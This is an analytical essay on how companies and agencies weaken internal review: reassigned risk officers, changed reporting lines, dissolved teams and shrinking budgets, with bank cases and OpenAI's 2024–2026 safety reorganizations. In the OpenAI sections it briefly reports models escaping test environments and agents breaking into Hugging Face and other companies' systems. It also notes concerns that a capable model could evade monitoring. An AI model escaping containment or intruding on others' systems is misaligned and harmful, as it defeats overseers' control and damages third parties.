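Richard Bowen remained employed at Citigroup while his responsibilities shrank. He was a chief underwriter whose staff checked the quality of home loans the bank bought from other lenders. In 2010 he testified to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the 2008 crisis. He said he had discovered in mid-2006 that about 60% of these loans were defective, meaning they broke the bank's own rules or lacked required documents. He warned managers repeatedly, and in November 2007 he emailed Robert Rubin, a senior board member, and several top executives.

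Bowen told the Commission that after his warnings he went from supervising 220 people to supervising two. He also said Citigroup cut his bonus and marked down his performance review. Outsiders would have had no way to see any of this, because the bank had no reason to announce a change in one manager's staff.

Citigroup replied that it had investigated Bowen's claims and revised its system of underwriting reviews. Rubin remembered that he or someone else had passed the email to the appropriate people, who acted on it promptly. Both answers are about the loans, and neither explains how Bowen was treated. The mortgage market was collapsing, so his team might have shrunk anyway. It would help to know what happened to the 218 people he lost. If they kept doing the same work under another manager, the collapse would not explain why they were taken from him.

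### Aleksander Madry at OpenAI

In July 2024, OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry from head of its preparedness team to a research project on AI reasoning. The team assessed whether the company's most advanced models could contribute to catastrophes, for example by helping someone build a weapon. After press reports made the move public, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Madry was working on a new and very important research project, and that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng would take over the team as part of unifying the company's safety work. OpenAI also said that Madry would continue to work on safety.

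Madry had not publicly complained about a model or about his treatment, and a senior researcher may well prefer research to running a review team. From outside, the change looks much like Antoncic's, in that a respected person got important new work and the company named successors. OpenAI later dissolved another group, its mission alignment team, and gave that team's head a new title. Madry's team continued, although Weng left the company within four months of the change.

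### Evidence of motive

A transfer that follows an objection is weak evidence of retaliation, because risk officers object as part of their job and almost any transfer will come after an objection. The evidence is stronger if the company starts looking for a successor during a dispute, gives a reason that does not fit the facts, grants the successor fewer powers, or penalizes the officer as well as moving them.

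By these standards, Bowen's account points most clearly to retaliation. A reorganization can take away someone's staff, but it doesn't normally lower their appraisal too. But the account is Bowen's own, which weakens it. Internal records showing who took over his staff, and how the bank appraised other managers that year, could support or undermine it.

The evidence from MF Global is more mixed. The company began looking for a new risk officer as the dispute grew, and the one it hired, Stockman, reported at a lower level than Roseman had. But Corzine's stated reason matched a real change in the business, and Stockman eventually challenged the trades too. Roseman believed that his views played a part, which is plausible, but he did not claim to know how the company had reached its decision.

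Lehman's emails and risk limits show that management wanted more risk than Antoncic did, but not who proposed transferring her to the policy job or why. Her successor received a broad mandate on paper. There is no public record of a dispute that Madry's transfer could have settled, so his case offers no evidence of a hostile motive.

A board that has to approve such a move can ask who first suggested it, when, and what the reviewer was contesting at the time. Outsiders rarely get this evidence. The board can also ask the departing reviewer, without the executives present, for a list of unresolved objections and pass it to the successor. At MF Global, Stockman could have learned from such a list in January 2011 what Roseman feared about the bonds, whatever Corzine's reason for replacing Roseman.

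## Changing who the reviewer reports to

Michael Roseman reported to MF Global's chief executive, while his successor reported to the chief operating officer. A company can make the same change without replacing the reviewer or changing her title or salary. The change still matters because the person she reports to has several powers over her, and each affects what she gains or loses by objecting.

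### Four powers in one line

A reviewer's manager usually sets her tasks, appraises her work, decides her pay and hears the concerns she can't settle with the people she reviews. A company can divide these powers among several people or move them one at a time. The table shows what might happen to Elena, the fictional head of risk, depending on who holds each power.

| Power | Held by the board's risk committee | Held by an executive who wants more lending |
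|---|---|---|
| Setting tasks | She spends the spring testing the property loans. | She spends the spring on a software project. |
| Appraising | The committee rates her on how early and accurately she warns it. | He rates her on how fast her team clears loan files. |
| Deciding pay | Her bonus doesn't depend on how much the bank lends. | Part of her bonus depends on lending growth. |
| Hearing concerns | Her objection reaches people with no lending targets. | Her objection reaches someone who wants the loan made. |

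The effect on pay is the easiest to calculate. Suppose Elena earns a salary of €200,000 and a bonus of up to €100,000. Her new boss ties half the bonus to a growth target that the bank has a 70% chance of meeting. If blocking one large loan lowers that chance to 60%, blocking it costs her €5,000 in expected pay. Her salary and maximum bonus haven't changed, so the bank can truthfully say it hasn't cut her pay.

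The power to hear concerns matters less often, but the other three affect whether Elena uses it. EU law lets her go directly to the board's overseers no matter who appraises her. But if the chief financial officer appraises her, she may use that right only in the worst cases, because he will probably find out that she bypassed him.

Some rules let only the board appoint or remove a reviewer but leave open who holds other powers over the reviewer. A 2017 circular from FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, made the board responsible for appointing and removing the chief risk officer, according to the text KPMG reproduced. A chief executive who can't remove the risk officer could still have a say in her objectives and performance rating.

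### The board, the chief executive or the business

At a bank, a reviewer who reports to the head of the unit she reviews has the most obvious conflict of interest, because every loan she stops counts against her boss's results. Reporting to the chief executive is better when one division takes risks at the expense of the others, because he answers for the whole bank's losses. But he is no more neutral than a division head when the risk comes from his own strategy, as it did at Lehman Brothers.

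Directors are less tied to sales targets than executives are, but they also see less of the reviewer's work. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, found that board risk committees at large US banks met about four times in 2006. A committee that meets once a quarter can hear a risk officer's objection and set her bonus, but it can't direct her daily work, and it may have to ask the executives how well she is doing.

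Directors may want more risk themselves. In the same study, banks with more independent directors did no better in the 2007–08 crisis, and in some comparisons did worse. Aebi and his co-authors suggested that boards had pushed the banks to take risks that seemed good for shareholders at the time. Lehman's directors said they had agreed with the firm's strategy.

Dual reporting gives a reviewer two bosses. A bank may place a risk manager inside its lending division, where she sees deals early, and have her answer to both the head of the division and the chief risk officer. If the two disagree, she has reason to side with the one who has more control over her pay and career.

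Suppose an organization chart shows a reviewer reporting equally to the division head and the chief risk officer, but the division head decides 60% of her €40,000 bonus and the chief risk officer decides 40%. If she blocks a deal and the division head halves his part, she loses €12,000. The chief risk officer would have to raise his part by 75% to make up the loss.

Washington Mutual, a large American home lender that failed in September 2008, used dual reporting. The risk officer for its home loans division answered both to Ronald Cathcart, who headed risk for the whole bank, and to the president of the division whose loans she had to check. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations made the bank a case study in its 2011 report on the financial crisis.

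Cathcart had trouble with his own reporting line too. He told the Subcommittee that management had shut him out of meetings, and that in early 2008 he warned a director that he could no longer do his job. The bank dismissed him within weeks. Its chief executive, Kerry Killinger, also chaired the board. This is Cathcart's account, and a bank with mounting losses may have had other reasons to change its managers. But it suggests that access to the board is of limited use to a risk officer if the chief executive can fire him for using it. The case also doesn't show how much harm dual reporting did, since lenders with other arrangements failed too when house prices fell.

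### Did banks do better when the risk officer reported to the board?

Aebi and colleagues tested whether banks' share returns differed depending on who the risk officer reported to. They started with 372 US banks and found details of the reporting line for 85 of the larger ones, mostly in annual reports for 2006. They then compared the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008, controlling for size, capital, types of business, earlier returns and several features of the board.

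In the main comparison, banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had returns 24 percentage points higher than banks in neither reporting group, and banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive had returns 28 points lower. The average bank among the 85 lost 26% of its share value over the period, so $100 of its shares fell to $74. The estimates imply that the same $100 would have fallen to about $98 at an otherwise average bank whose risk officer reported to the board, and to about $46 at one whose risk officer reported to the chief executive.

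Profits showed the same pattern. Over 2007 and 2008 together, the average bank earned a 10.7% return on its shareholders' equity. A reporting line to the board was associated with a return 9.5 percentage points higher, and a reporting line to the chief executive with a return 16.6 points lower.

Differences this large should arouse suspicion. Only seven of the 85 risk officers reported to the board and only six to the chief executive, so one or two unusual banks could have changed either estimate substantially. The published statistics imply a plausible range of about 7 to 41 points for the gain from reporting to the board, and of almost nothing to 55 points for the loss from reporting to the chief executive. The other 72 banks are also a mixed comparison group, since 52 of them had no chief risk officer on the executive board.

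Other formal arrangements made less difference. Putting the chief risk officer on the executive board had no clear link with share returns. Having a board risk committee was associated with returns 31 points lower, but each meeting the committee held during the year was associated with returns about 5 points higher. On those estimates, a bank with a committee did better than one without only if the committee met at least seven times a year. Frequent meetings may themselves help, or they may just be a sign that directors took risk seriously.

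Share returns are also an imperfect measure of good review. A risk officer who keeps a bank out of a boom costs its shareholders money until the boom ends, but the study covers only the bust. The study acknowledges that its recommended structure, in which the chief executive and the chief risk officer would ideally both report to the board, might lower performance in normal years.

### The strength of the whole risk function

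In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012; final version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013), Ellul and Yerramilli followed slightly fewer banks over a much longer period and did not focus on the reporting line. They studied 72 listed US bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

"Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk" uses company filings for 1994 to 2009 to build an index of how strong and independent each company's risk function was. Four of the index's six parts concern the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board's risk committee had an independent member with financial experience and whether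 the committee met more often than average. The six parts are weighted statistically by how they varied together. Wells Fargo scored 1.27 for 2005–06, and Citigroup, where Richard Bowen worked, scored 0.48.

They measured risk mainly by a bank's average share-price loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which was typically 4.7%. A bank whose index was one standard deviation higher had a loss about 5% smaller the next year, or roughly 4.4% instead of 4.7%. When they compared each bank only with itself in other years, the difference grew to 13%, or a loss of about 4.1%.

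Banks with higher scores before the crisis also had fewer bad loans, better profits and smaller losses on their worst days in 2007 and 2008. The link between higher scores and holding fewer of the riskier mortgage securities disappeared once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the very largest banks holding disproportionately many of them. The general pattern held when they added ten investment firms, including Lehman Brothers and MF Global.

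The study provides less evidence about any single feature of a risk function. When separate measures of the risk officer's relative pay and the board's oversight replaced the index, and each bank was compared with itself over time, neither measure had a clear link with risk. An alternative index that also counted whether management's main risk committee reported to the board instead of the chief executive gave similar results, but that doesn't show that the committee's reporting line itself made a difference.

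Later researchers have not settled which features to count. *Modeling the Relation of Bank Governance and Risk Management*, an Auburn University dissertation, replicates earlier work and then searches a larger set of variables for a more effective index.

### Cautious banks may choose strong risk officers

A bank run by cautious people may make safer loans and also pay its risk officer well, give her a line to the board and listen to her. It would come through a crisis well even if she had changed nothing. Conversely, a bank that plans to take large risks may hire a strong risk officer to manage them, which would make risk officers look less useful than they are.

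To see which pattern was more common, Ellul and Yerramilli looked at how banks responded to the Russian financial crisis of 1998. Banks that did badly in the crisis had weaker risk functions over the following decade and improved them no faster than others. If banks matched their controls to their risks, those with the heaviest losses should have strengthened their risk functions most. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is slow to change, so the objection about cautious banks is serious.

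Comparing each bank with itself over time deals with part of the problem, because a lasting culture of caution can't explain why the same bank has less risk in some years than in others. But a bank can also become more cautious after a scare. It might then cut its risks and promote its risk officer in the same year, and the promotion would seem to have caused the cut.

Ellul and Yerramilli therefore looked for changes in the risk function that didn't come from the bank's own attitude to risk. They predicted each bank's index from 2001 onwards using the average improvement between 1998 and 2000 among other banks of similar size. Banks of all sizes strengthened their risk functions in those years, partly because of the 1998 losses and partly because a 1999 law let banks enter new kinds of business. Banks with a higher predicted index still had lower risk.

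This test assumes that reforms at similar-sized banks have no other connection with a bank's later risk. That is debatable, since banks of the same size often have similar customers and the same supervisors. The prediction was also only moderately strong, slightly below the threshold economists often use. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded that changing attitudes to risk couldn't explain the whole result, but thought both explanations mattered in practice and were very difficult to separate.

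Aebi and colleagues had fewer ways to answer the objection because, they said, no valid instruments (outside influences of this kind) existed for their study. They used reporting lines from 2006, so the crisis can't have caused them. They also controlled for each bank's share performance in the 1998 crisis, and the estimates for the 75 banks with 1998 share data were slightly larger. Neither step rules out that unusually careful banks chose to have their risk officers report to the board.

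The two studies are some reason for a board to care about a risk officer's standing, but they compare banks that mostly chose their own arrangements. Neither study followed what happened after a bank moved an existing risk officer to a different boss, which is the change that matters when someone sidelines a reviewer this way.

### OpenAI puts safety under research

In July 2026, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, who had the new title of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head while the company looked for a permanent one. Stan (2026) reported these changes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, based on an account in Wired.

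Chen wrote in his memo that demands on safety were increasing because "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and release cycles had become much shorter. He also wanted to integrate safety with model development, according to Jackson Chen's Engadget article, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026). Jackson Chen also reported that the company was keeping its head of preparedness.

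There is a good argument for this. Suppose training a model takes ten weeks and the company releases it two weeks later. A safety team that starts after training has two weeks to find problems, and by then most of them are expensive to fix. A team that works beside the researchers has twelve weeks and can ask for changes during training. It also learns about problems that researchers might not mention to outsiders. Glaese also knows the subject. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* reports that she was already head of alignment, the work of making models behave as intended.

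The newsletter aidatumpoint, in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, objected to the new chain of command. By its account, the safety teams report to Glaese, who reports to Chen, the head of research. If a safety team wants to delay a model that the researchers want to finish, Chen is responsible for both sides. Chen may decide well, but can settle the dispute without anyone outside research hearing of it. Chen also has a reason to decide against the delay if judged mainly on research progress.

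The two arguments concern different things a reviewer needs, so both can be right. In the earlier illustration with five conditions, raising the chance that a reviewer is informed from 0.3 to 0.9 triples her chance of stopping a bad decision. The merger would cancel that gain if it also cut the chance that her objection binds from 0.9 to 0.3. Nobody outside OpenAI has the figures to tell which effect is larger.

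It is also unclear how much the merger changed. Stan noted that OpenAI had already folded its safety organization into a structure under a research lead less than two years earlier. If that arrangement was still in place in July, the safety teams already worked under research, and the new title mostly made this visible. Heidecke's departure also doesn't prove that he objected. He left after the reorganization, but people also leave because a change removes the job they wanted or because they found a better one.

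Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, also left OpenAI in July, and by mid-August the head of ethics had left too, after less than a year. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed these exits with those of the chief revenue officer and other business executives, which makes it harder to read them as a campaign against safety staff. Axios also cited a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganization. The teams were changing bosses when the company most needed their attention, because those models had just escaped their test environments and broken into other companies' systems.

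The published accounts cover only one part of the reporting line, which is who manages the safety teams. A director who wanted to judge the merger would also need to know who sets the pay of the head of safety systems, what Glaese's bonus depends on, and whether the head can take an objection to the board without first asking Glaese or Chen.

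## Dissolving the review team

When OpenAI put its safety teams under research in July 2026, the teams got a new boss but were not broken up. A company can go further and dissolve a review team without firing anyone, by moving its members to other units and dividing their work by subject. Every test may still have someone running it, but if the team also judged whether a decision was safe overall, that task can end up assigned to nobody.

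Elena's bank took this risk when it moved her six property analysts into the lending departments. Suppose three departments each lend €20 million to companies owned by the same developer, and the bank's limit for any one borrower is €50 million. Each department's analyst sees only that department's €20 million and correctly finds nothing wrong with those loans, but the bank has lent €60 million in total. The analysts would probably have noticed this when they wrote one report together.

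### Five things to trace

A board that asks only whether the team still exists may get a truthful yes and learn very little. It learns more by following five things from the old arrangement to the new one:

- **People.** Where did each member go, who appraises them now, and how much of their time do they still spend on review?
- **Tasks.** Does each task have a named owner, including the task of combining the findings?
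- **Decision rights.** Could the team approve, delay or block anything, and who can do so now?
- **Budget.** Did the money, posts and computing power move with the people?
- **Board access.** Did the team report to the directors, and who sends them that report now?

How much a dissolution matters depends on what power the team had. If a company breaks up a research group, it may lose research, but this doesn't change who can stop a release. Press reports often use "safety team" for both research groups and teams that can stop a release, which hides the difference.

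### OpenAI's research and mission teams

OpenAI ended three such teams between May 2024 and February 2026, and the Financial Times reported the end of a fourth in July 2026. In the table, AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the work people do.

| Team and date | Main job | Part in release decisions | What happened to the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, May 2024 | Research on controlling AI more capable than people | No published role | Both heads resigned and the others joined other research groups |
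| AGI readiness, October 2024 | Advice on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI | No published role | The head resigned and the others moved to other teams |
| Mission alignment, February 2026 | Promoting the company's mission | No published role | Seven people moved, and the head became "chief futurist" |
| Preparedness, July 2026 (disputed) | Testing models for catastrophic risks | Tests and advice, but no veto | Leaders for each subject report to the head of safety |

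OpenAI's superalignment team broke up when its heads, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. The breakup seemed to contradict OpenAI's public promise to give the team 20% of the company's computing power. Leike said that safety had come second to "shiny products". OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research.

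The order of events makes Lawfare's inference weaker than it looks, because a research group that loses both its leaders at once may be hard to keep together. Their successor's short tenure is more worrying. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over the alignment work but left for the rival company Anthropic in August, less than three months later.

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI readiness team, chose to leave and said he wanted more freedom to publish. The company moved the team's economists under its new chief economist and spread the rest over other teams. Brundage thought neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, and he said OpenAI's leaders would not find this controversial. His team mainly produced this kind of cross-company judgment. Economists can continue their research under another manager, but no single department is a natural place to assess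 the whole company's readiness.

Accounts of the mission alignment team's purpose differ. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI created the team in 2024 to promote the mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quoted the company's description of work to keep AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Neither description includes a right to approve anything. OpenAI confirmed that it had reassigned the members and called the change routine reorganization. Joshua Achiam, the team's head, held his new title for about six months before he too left.

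Some critics see a single pattern in these changes. In August 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that people focused on AGI safety and preparedness were "being increasingly marginalized". OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Two years later, *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, a report by the Italian news agency Adnkronos, argued that the series of closures could hardly be an organizational coincidence.

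The three closures suggest that OpenAI found it easy to do without separate safety groups. They give less support to the idea that it meant to weaken review, since two of them followed resignations and none of the teams had a formal say over releases. OpenAI also closed commercial projects, including its video app Sora.

### What the preparedness team could decide

Only the preparedness team had a written part in release decisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) made the team responsible for testing models in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomous action. The team also kept a scorecard of risk levels. OpenAI committed not to release a model that scored above "medium" after safeguards, so the team's measurements could block a release.

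But the team couldn't enforce that limit itself. It sent its findings to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff appointed by the company's executives. The panel's chair passed a recommendation to the chief executive or someone he designated, who made the decision. The board could reverse it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the team had no formal authority over a release, but it could have real authority because it knew most about the risks.

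The 2023 rules also required the team to send a monthly report directly to the board, as well as to the advisory group and the executives. OpenAI added that the board would receive the appropriate documents without having to ask for them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps the same decision-makers as the 2023 version, but its appendix on who decides leaves out the preparedness team. The appendix also omits the monthly report and the assurance that directors would receive documents without asking. Instead, the directors "can review decisions" and require information from the executives. In 2023 the team could ask for an urgent review of a fast-growing risk. In 2025 OpenAI wrote only that "we can request a fast track", without specifying who could make the request.

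These changes date from April 2025, fifteen months before the reported dissolution. The team may have kept sending monthly reports, since a company can do more than its documents require. Comparing the two documents, as well as the organization charts, would help show when the team lost its standing.

OpenAI made its board's Safety and Security Committee independent of management in September 2024, with Zico Kolter as chair (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). OpenAI (2025) later confirmed that the committee could delay a release until the company had resolved any safety concerns. To use that power well, the committee needs someone to tell it about the concerns in time.

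### The disputed end of the preparedness team

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), which relays the report, senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI described the change as streamlining before its planned IPO.

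An OpenAI spokesperson then denied the main claim, telling Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company gave the same statement to other outlets, including ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). According to the statement, OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

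In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologized for the article's first version and wrote that, as its editors understood it, the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated her article on 18 August.

The two sides disagree about whether a team called Preparedness still exists, but Constantin described the division of work as "not in dispute". Different people lead the work on different dangers, and the person whose whole job was to lead preparedness has moved. OpenAI could call the remaining people a team, and a reporter could say the team is gone, without either being wrong about who does what.

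Scandinaro had not been in the post for long. Mint's *'Things to move fast'* reported that Sam Altman announced the appointment in February 2026, calling Scandinaro by far the best candidate he had met and saying he would "sleep better tonight". According to Adnkronos, Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on AI that improves itself. That is one of the risks the preparedness work covers, so his new job is narrower but related.

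OpenAI's explanations don't fit together perfectly. Company president Greg Brockman said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, which sounds like more than one man changing jobs. But he may have been talking about the wider reorganization in July, in which case both explanations could be true.

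### Who judges the combined risk

Constantin concluded that "no single team now holds the whole picture". That may be correct about teams, but OpenAI's 2025 rules require the Safety Advisory Group to review all relevant reports for every covered release and assess the risks that remain after safeguards. Jain could combine the findings too, since all the subject leaders report to her, but she is also responsible for the rest of the company's safety work.

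The advisory group is a poor substitute if the subject teams don't talk to each other. Its members are leaders from across the company, so most of them presumably have other work, and they depend on the reports they receive. The executives choose them for one-year terms and can decide without them. Sandhini Agarwal, who was leading the group in spring 2025, left OpenAI in July 2026, the same month the preparedness work reportedly changed hands.

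Combining the findings matters because one danger can make another worse. OpenAI warned in 2025 that a model with strong hacking skills, if it could also act for long periods on its own, might get around the company's monitoring, which could compromise its ability to track every other risk. So a biology team that relies on monitoring to catch misuse needs to know what the cybersecurity team has found. If each team reports only on its own subject, both reports may look acceptable even though the model isn't safe.

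A few public documents may eventually show where the job has gone. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its main rules on severe risks, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California and EU law, lists a "Head of Preparedness" among the people who may propose changes to it. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to that document within 30 days, with reasons. If the title disappears, readers can check who received the right to propose changes.

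In October Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, addressed an open letter to the board committee, the advisory group and a Mission Advisory Council. They wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that these bodies were responsible for overseeing safety. Wang had co-led a program on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Such a program would be a natural place to bring separate findings together, but she is no longer there to help run it.

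Public accounts of the preparedness team leave large gaps in the list of five. They show who leads which subject, but not whether the team's budget moved with the work or whether anyone still sends the board a regular report covering all the risks together. The board committee can find out both by asking.

### Microsoft and Meta in 2023

Microsoft dissolved its ethics and society team in two steps. The team had about 30 people in 2020. In October 2022, Microsoft moved most of them to product groups. It laid off the remaining seven or so in March 2023 as part of wider job cuts. Platformer, which broke the story, had a recording of a Microsoft vice president telling staff in 2022 that top executives wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly.

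Microsoft kept its central Office of Responsible AI, which wrote the company's principles, but dissolved the ethics team, which worked closely with product designers. According to former members of the team, engineers often couldn't see how the principles applied to a product, and the team's job was to show them. The following year Microsoft counted more than 400 people working on responsible AI, over half of them full-time. This makes it hard to argue that Microsoft abandoned the subject, but the total doesn't show whether anyone took over the ethics team's job.

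Meta split up its responsible AI team in November 2023, as The Information reported. Most members joined the group that built generative AI products, and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta said the former members would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. According to Business Insider, the team already had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other departments before it could put its ideas into practice.

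A month later Meta published Purple Llama, a set of free tools for testing the safety of AI models, so some of this work continued. In 2025 NPR reported on internal plans to automate up to 90% of Meta's reviews of privacy and other risks to users. Meta replied that people would still judge new and complicated cases. Those reviews were a different process from the one the responsible AI team had worked on, and the team's breakup doesn't explain the plan to automate them.

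### Paul Moore at HBOS

Banks reorganize their review teams too, and the reviewer may lose their job. Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, the British bank formed in 2001 from Halifax and Bank of Scotland. His team checked whether the bank followed the financial regulator's rules, including its rules on selling products. In late 2004 HBOS reorganized its risk management under a new group risk director. The chief executive, James Crosby, gave that post to Jo Dawson, a sales manager, and Moore lost his job.

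Moore gave evidence to the House of Commons Treasury Committee in February 2009, after HBOS had nearly collapsed and Lloyds had bought it. He said he had warned the board that the bank was growing too fast and that its controls had not kept up with its sales culture, and that Crosby had dismissed him for it. Crosby rejected the allegations but resigned that week as deputy chairman of the Financial Services Authority, the regulator. HBOS maintained that Moore had left because of the reorganization, an explanation that employers can also use as a legal defense.

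HBOS had asked KPMG to investigate Moore's claims, and in 2005 KPMG concluded that the evidence did not support them. Moore objected that KPMG was also the bank's auditor. The objection is fair, because an auditor wants to keep its client and may have to defend its own earlier work, but it doesn't show that KPMG was wrong about why he lost his job. HBOS settled Moore's legal claim, so no tribunal decided the question.

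In *'An accident waiting to happen'* (2013), the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards took a very different view of the risk function, calling it "a cardinal area of weakness in the bank". The Commission found that successive group risk directors lacked experience in risk management and hoped for promotion elsewhere in the bank. The business divisions, rather than the centre, had the real influence over risk. In a 2015 report, British regulators also criticized how weakly the bank's control staff had challenged the divisions.

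These findings support Moore's general criticism of the bank and make the choice of a sales manager to lead the function look worse. They don't establish Crosby's motive. They also don't show that Moore would have saved the bank, because HBOS lost most of its money on corporate lending, foreign loans and its treasury's investments. Moore's job was to check compliance with the regulator's rules, not the quality of loans to property companies.

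A board that looked only at the organization chart would have approved the reorganization, which put all risk work under one senior director and so could have strengthened review. To judge its likely effect, the board would have had to ask about the new director's experience and what she could do when a division ignored her.

### Homeland Security's oversight offices

In March 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security announced that it was cutting nearly all the staff, about 300 people, of three offices that Congress had created by statute. Such offices should be harder to dissolve than a team at a company. One of the three investigated civil rights complaints, another helped people who had problems with immigration applications, and the third inspected immigration detention. The department said the offices had obstructed immigration enforcement by "adding bureaucratic hurdles".

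Three nonprofit groups sued in the federal court in Washington that April. They argued that the department had in effect closed the offices, which only Congress could do. The government told the court in May 2025 that the offices still existed and would perform the duties Congress required, and that the department would hire new staff for them.

No court had yet ruled that the cuts were illegal, but the government's answer had already changed the dispute. As with the cuts to Elena's staff, the question was now how many people an office needs to do its work properly, and Congress had not specified a number.

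The AI companies ended the teams but kept most of the people. The department dismissed most of its people and left the offices in place, so in both cases someone can truthfully deny that the review has ended. The statute gave outsiders a published list of duties to compare with the department's work and a court in which to demand an answer, neither of which they have at OpenAI or Meta.

### Embedded specialists or a central team

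Companies that break up a central team often argue, with some justification, that specialists catch more problems when they work beside the people who build the product. When OpenAI divided its tests by type of risk in 2023, it reasoned that experts in each field could design better tests. A biologist knows which laboratory steps are hard for a beginner, but a general safety reviewer may not. The former Microsoft staff similarly described engineers who couldn't apply central principles without help.

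The case against embedding is that a specialist who finds a problem has the same conflict of interest as any reviewer who reports to the business, and she sees only one product or subject. HBOS is a warning, since its divisions had their own risk staff and the central risk function was too weak to correct them. But it is only one bank, and its central risk directors were poorly qualified, so it can't show how embedded staff would perform alongside a strong central function.

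Closing a central review team can leave more problems unfixed, even if the remaining reviewers are better at noticing them. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that embedded specialists notice 80% of serious problems but get only half of those fixed because their managers overrule them. They fix 40% of all serious problems. A central team notices only 50% but gets 90% of those fixed, or 45% of the total. If the two miss problems independently of each other, a company with both fixes 67%. Closing the central team reduces that to 40%.

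The real gain from having both is probably smaller. A central team learns much of what it knows from the specialists, so it will often miss what they miss. If managers rarely overruled the specialists, embedding alone would also do much better than in this example. Counts of problems found and fixed before and after a reorganization would help settle the argument, but outsiders don't have them for any of the AI teams described here.

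The argument for embedding is therefore a good reason to put specialists in product teams. It isn't a reason to give up the central team, unless the company can't afford both or the central team only adds delay. A small company may well be unable to afford both. OpenAI, with annual revenue of about $40 billion in August 2026, could less plausibly say that.

OpenAI has since begun to bring in reviewers who work inside the company but are employed elsewhere. In November 2026 it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations would do this work, under rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. They will be able to see unreleased models, training data and source code, and to talk to the engineers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The announcement came the same week that California sued OpenAI,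 alleging that it put growth above safety.

These assessors don't depend on an OpenAI manager for promotion, which removes one weakness of embedded review. But OpenAI has divided their work too. METR examines the largest training run, Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, Apollo Research checks whether models could secretly work against their developers, and Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The published descriptions of their tasks don't mention a power to stop a release. Someone inside OpenAI still has to combine their findings with those of the company's own subject leaders and give the board committee an overall assessment.

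## Cutting budget, staff and computing power

A review team can keep its name, its head and its reporting line and still become too small for its job. At Elena's bank, the risk function shrank from 40 people to 31 without anyone proposing a cut, because people left at an ordinary rate of about 15% a year and the bank didn't replace them for eighteen months.

### How a team shrinks without an open cut

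A flat budget has a similar effect when the business grows. Suppose the risk function gets €6 million every year, the cost of its work rises 4% a year and the bank's lending grows 15% a year. After three years, the €6 million buys 11% less work, which has to cover 52% more lending. The bank can truthfully tell its board that it never cut the risk budget, although each euro of lending gets 42% less review.

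Executives can also refuse to buy a tool that reviewers need. Suppose Elena's 31 analysts spend two days of each five-day week collecting loan data by hand, and a €300,000 system would reduce that to half a day. Without the system, the team loses about nine analysts' worth of work, as much as it lost to the hiring freeze, but the refusal appears in the accounts only as money saved.

Another method is to keep the staff but give them less time. Three unnamed people said in a report carried by the Sun Journal that some members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressured in spring 2024 to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks so that the company could launch its GPT-4o model in May. Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party. The Decoder noted reports that the company had squeezed the testing into one week. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged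 that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

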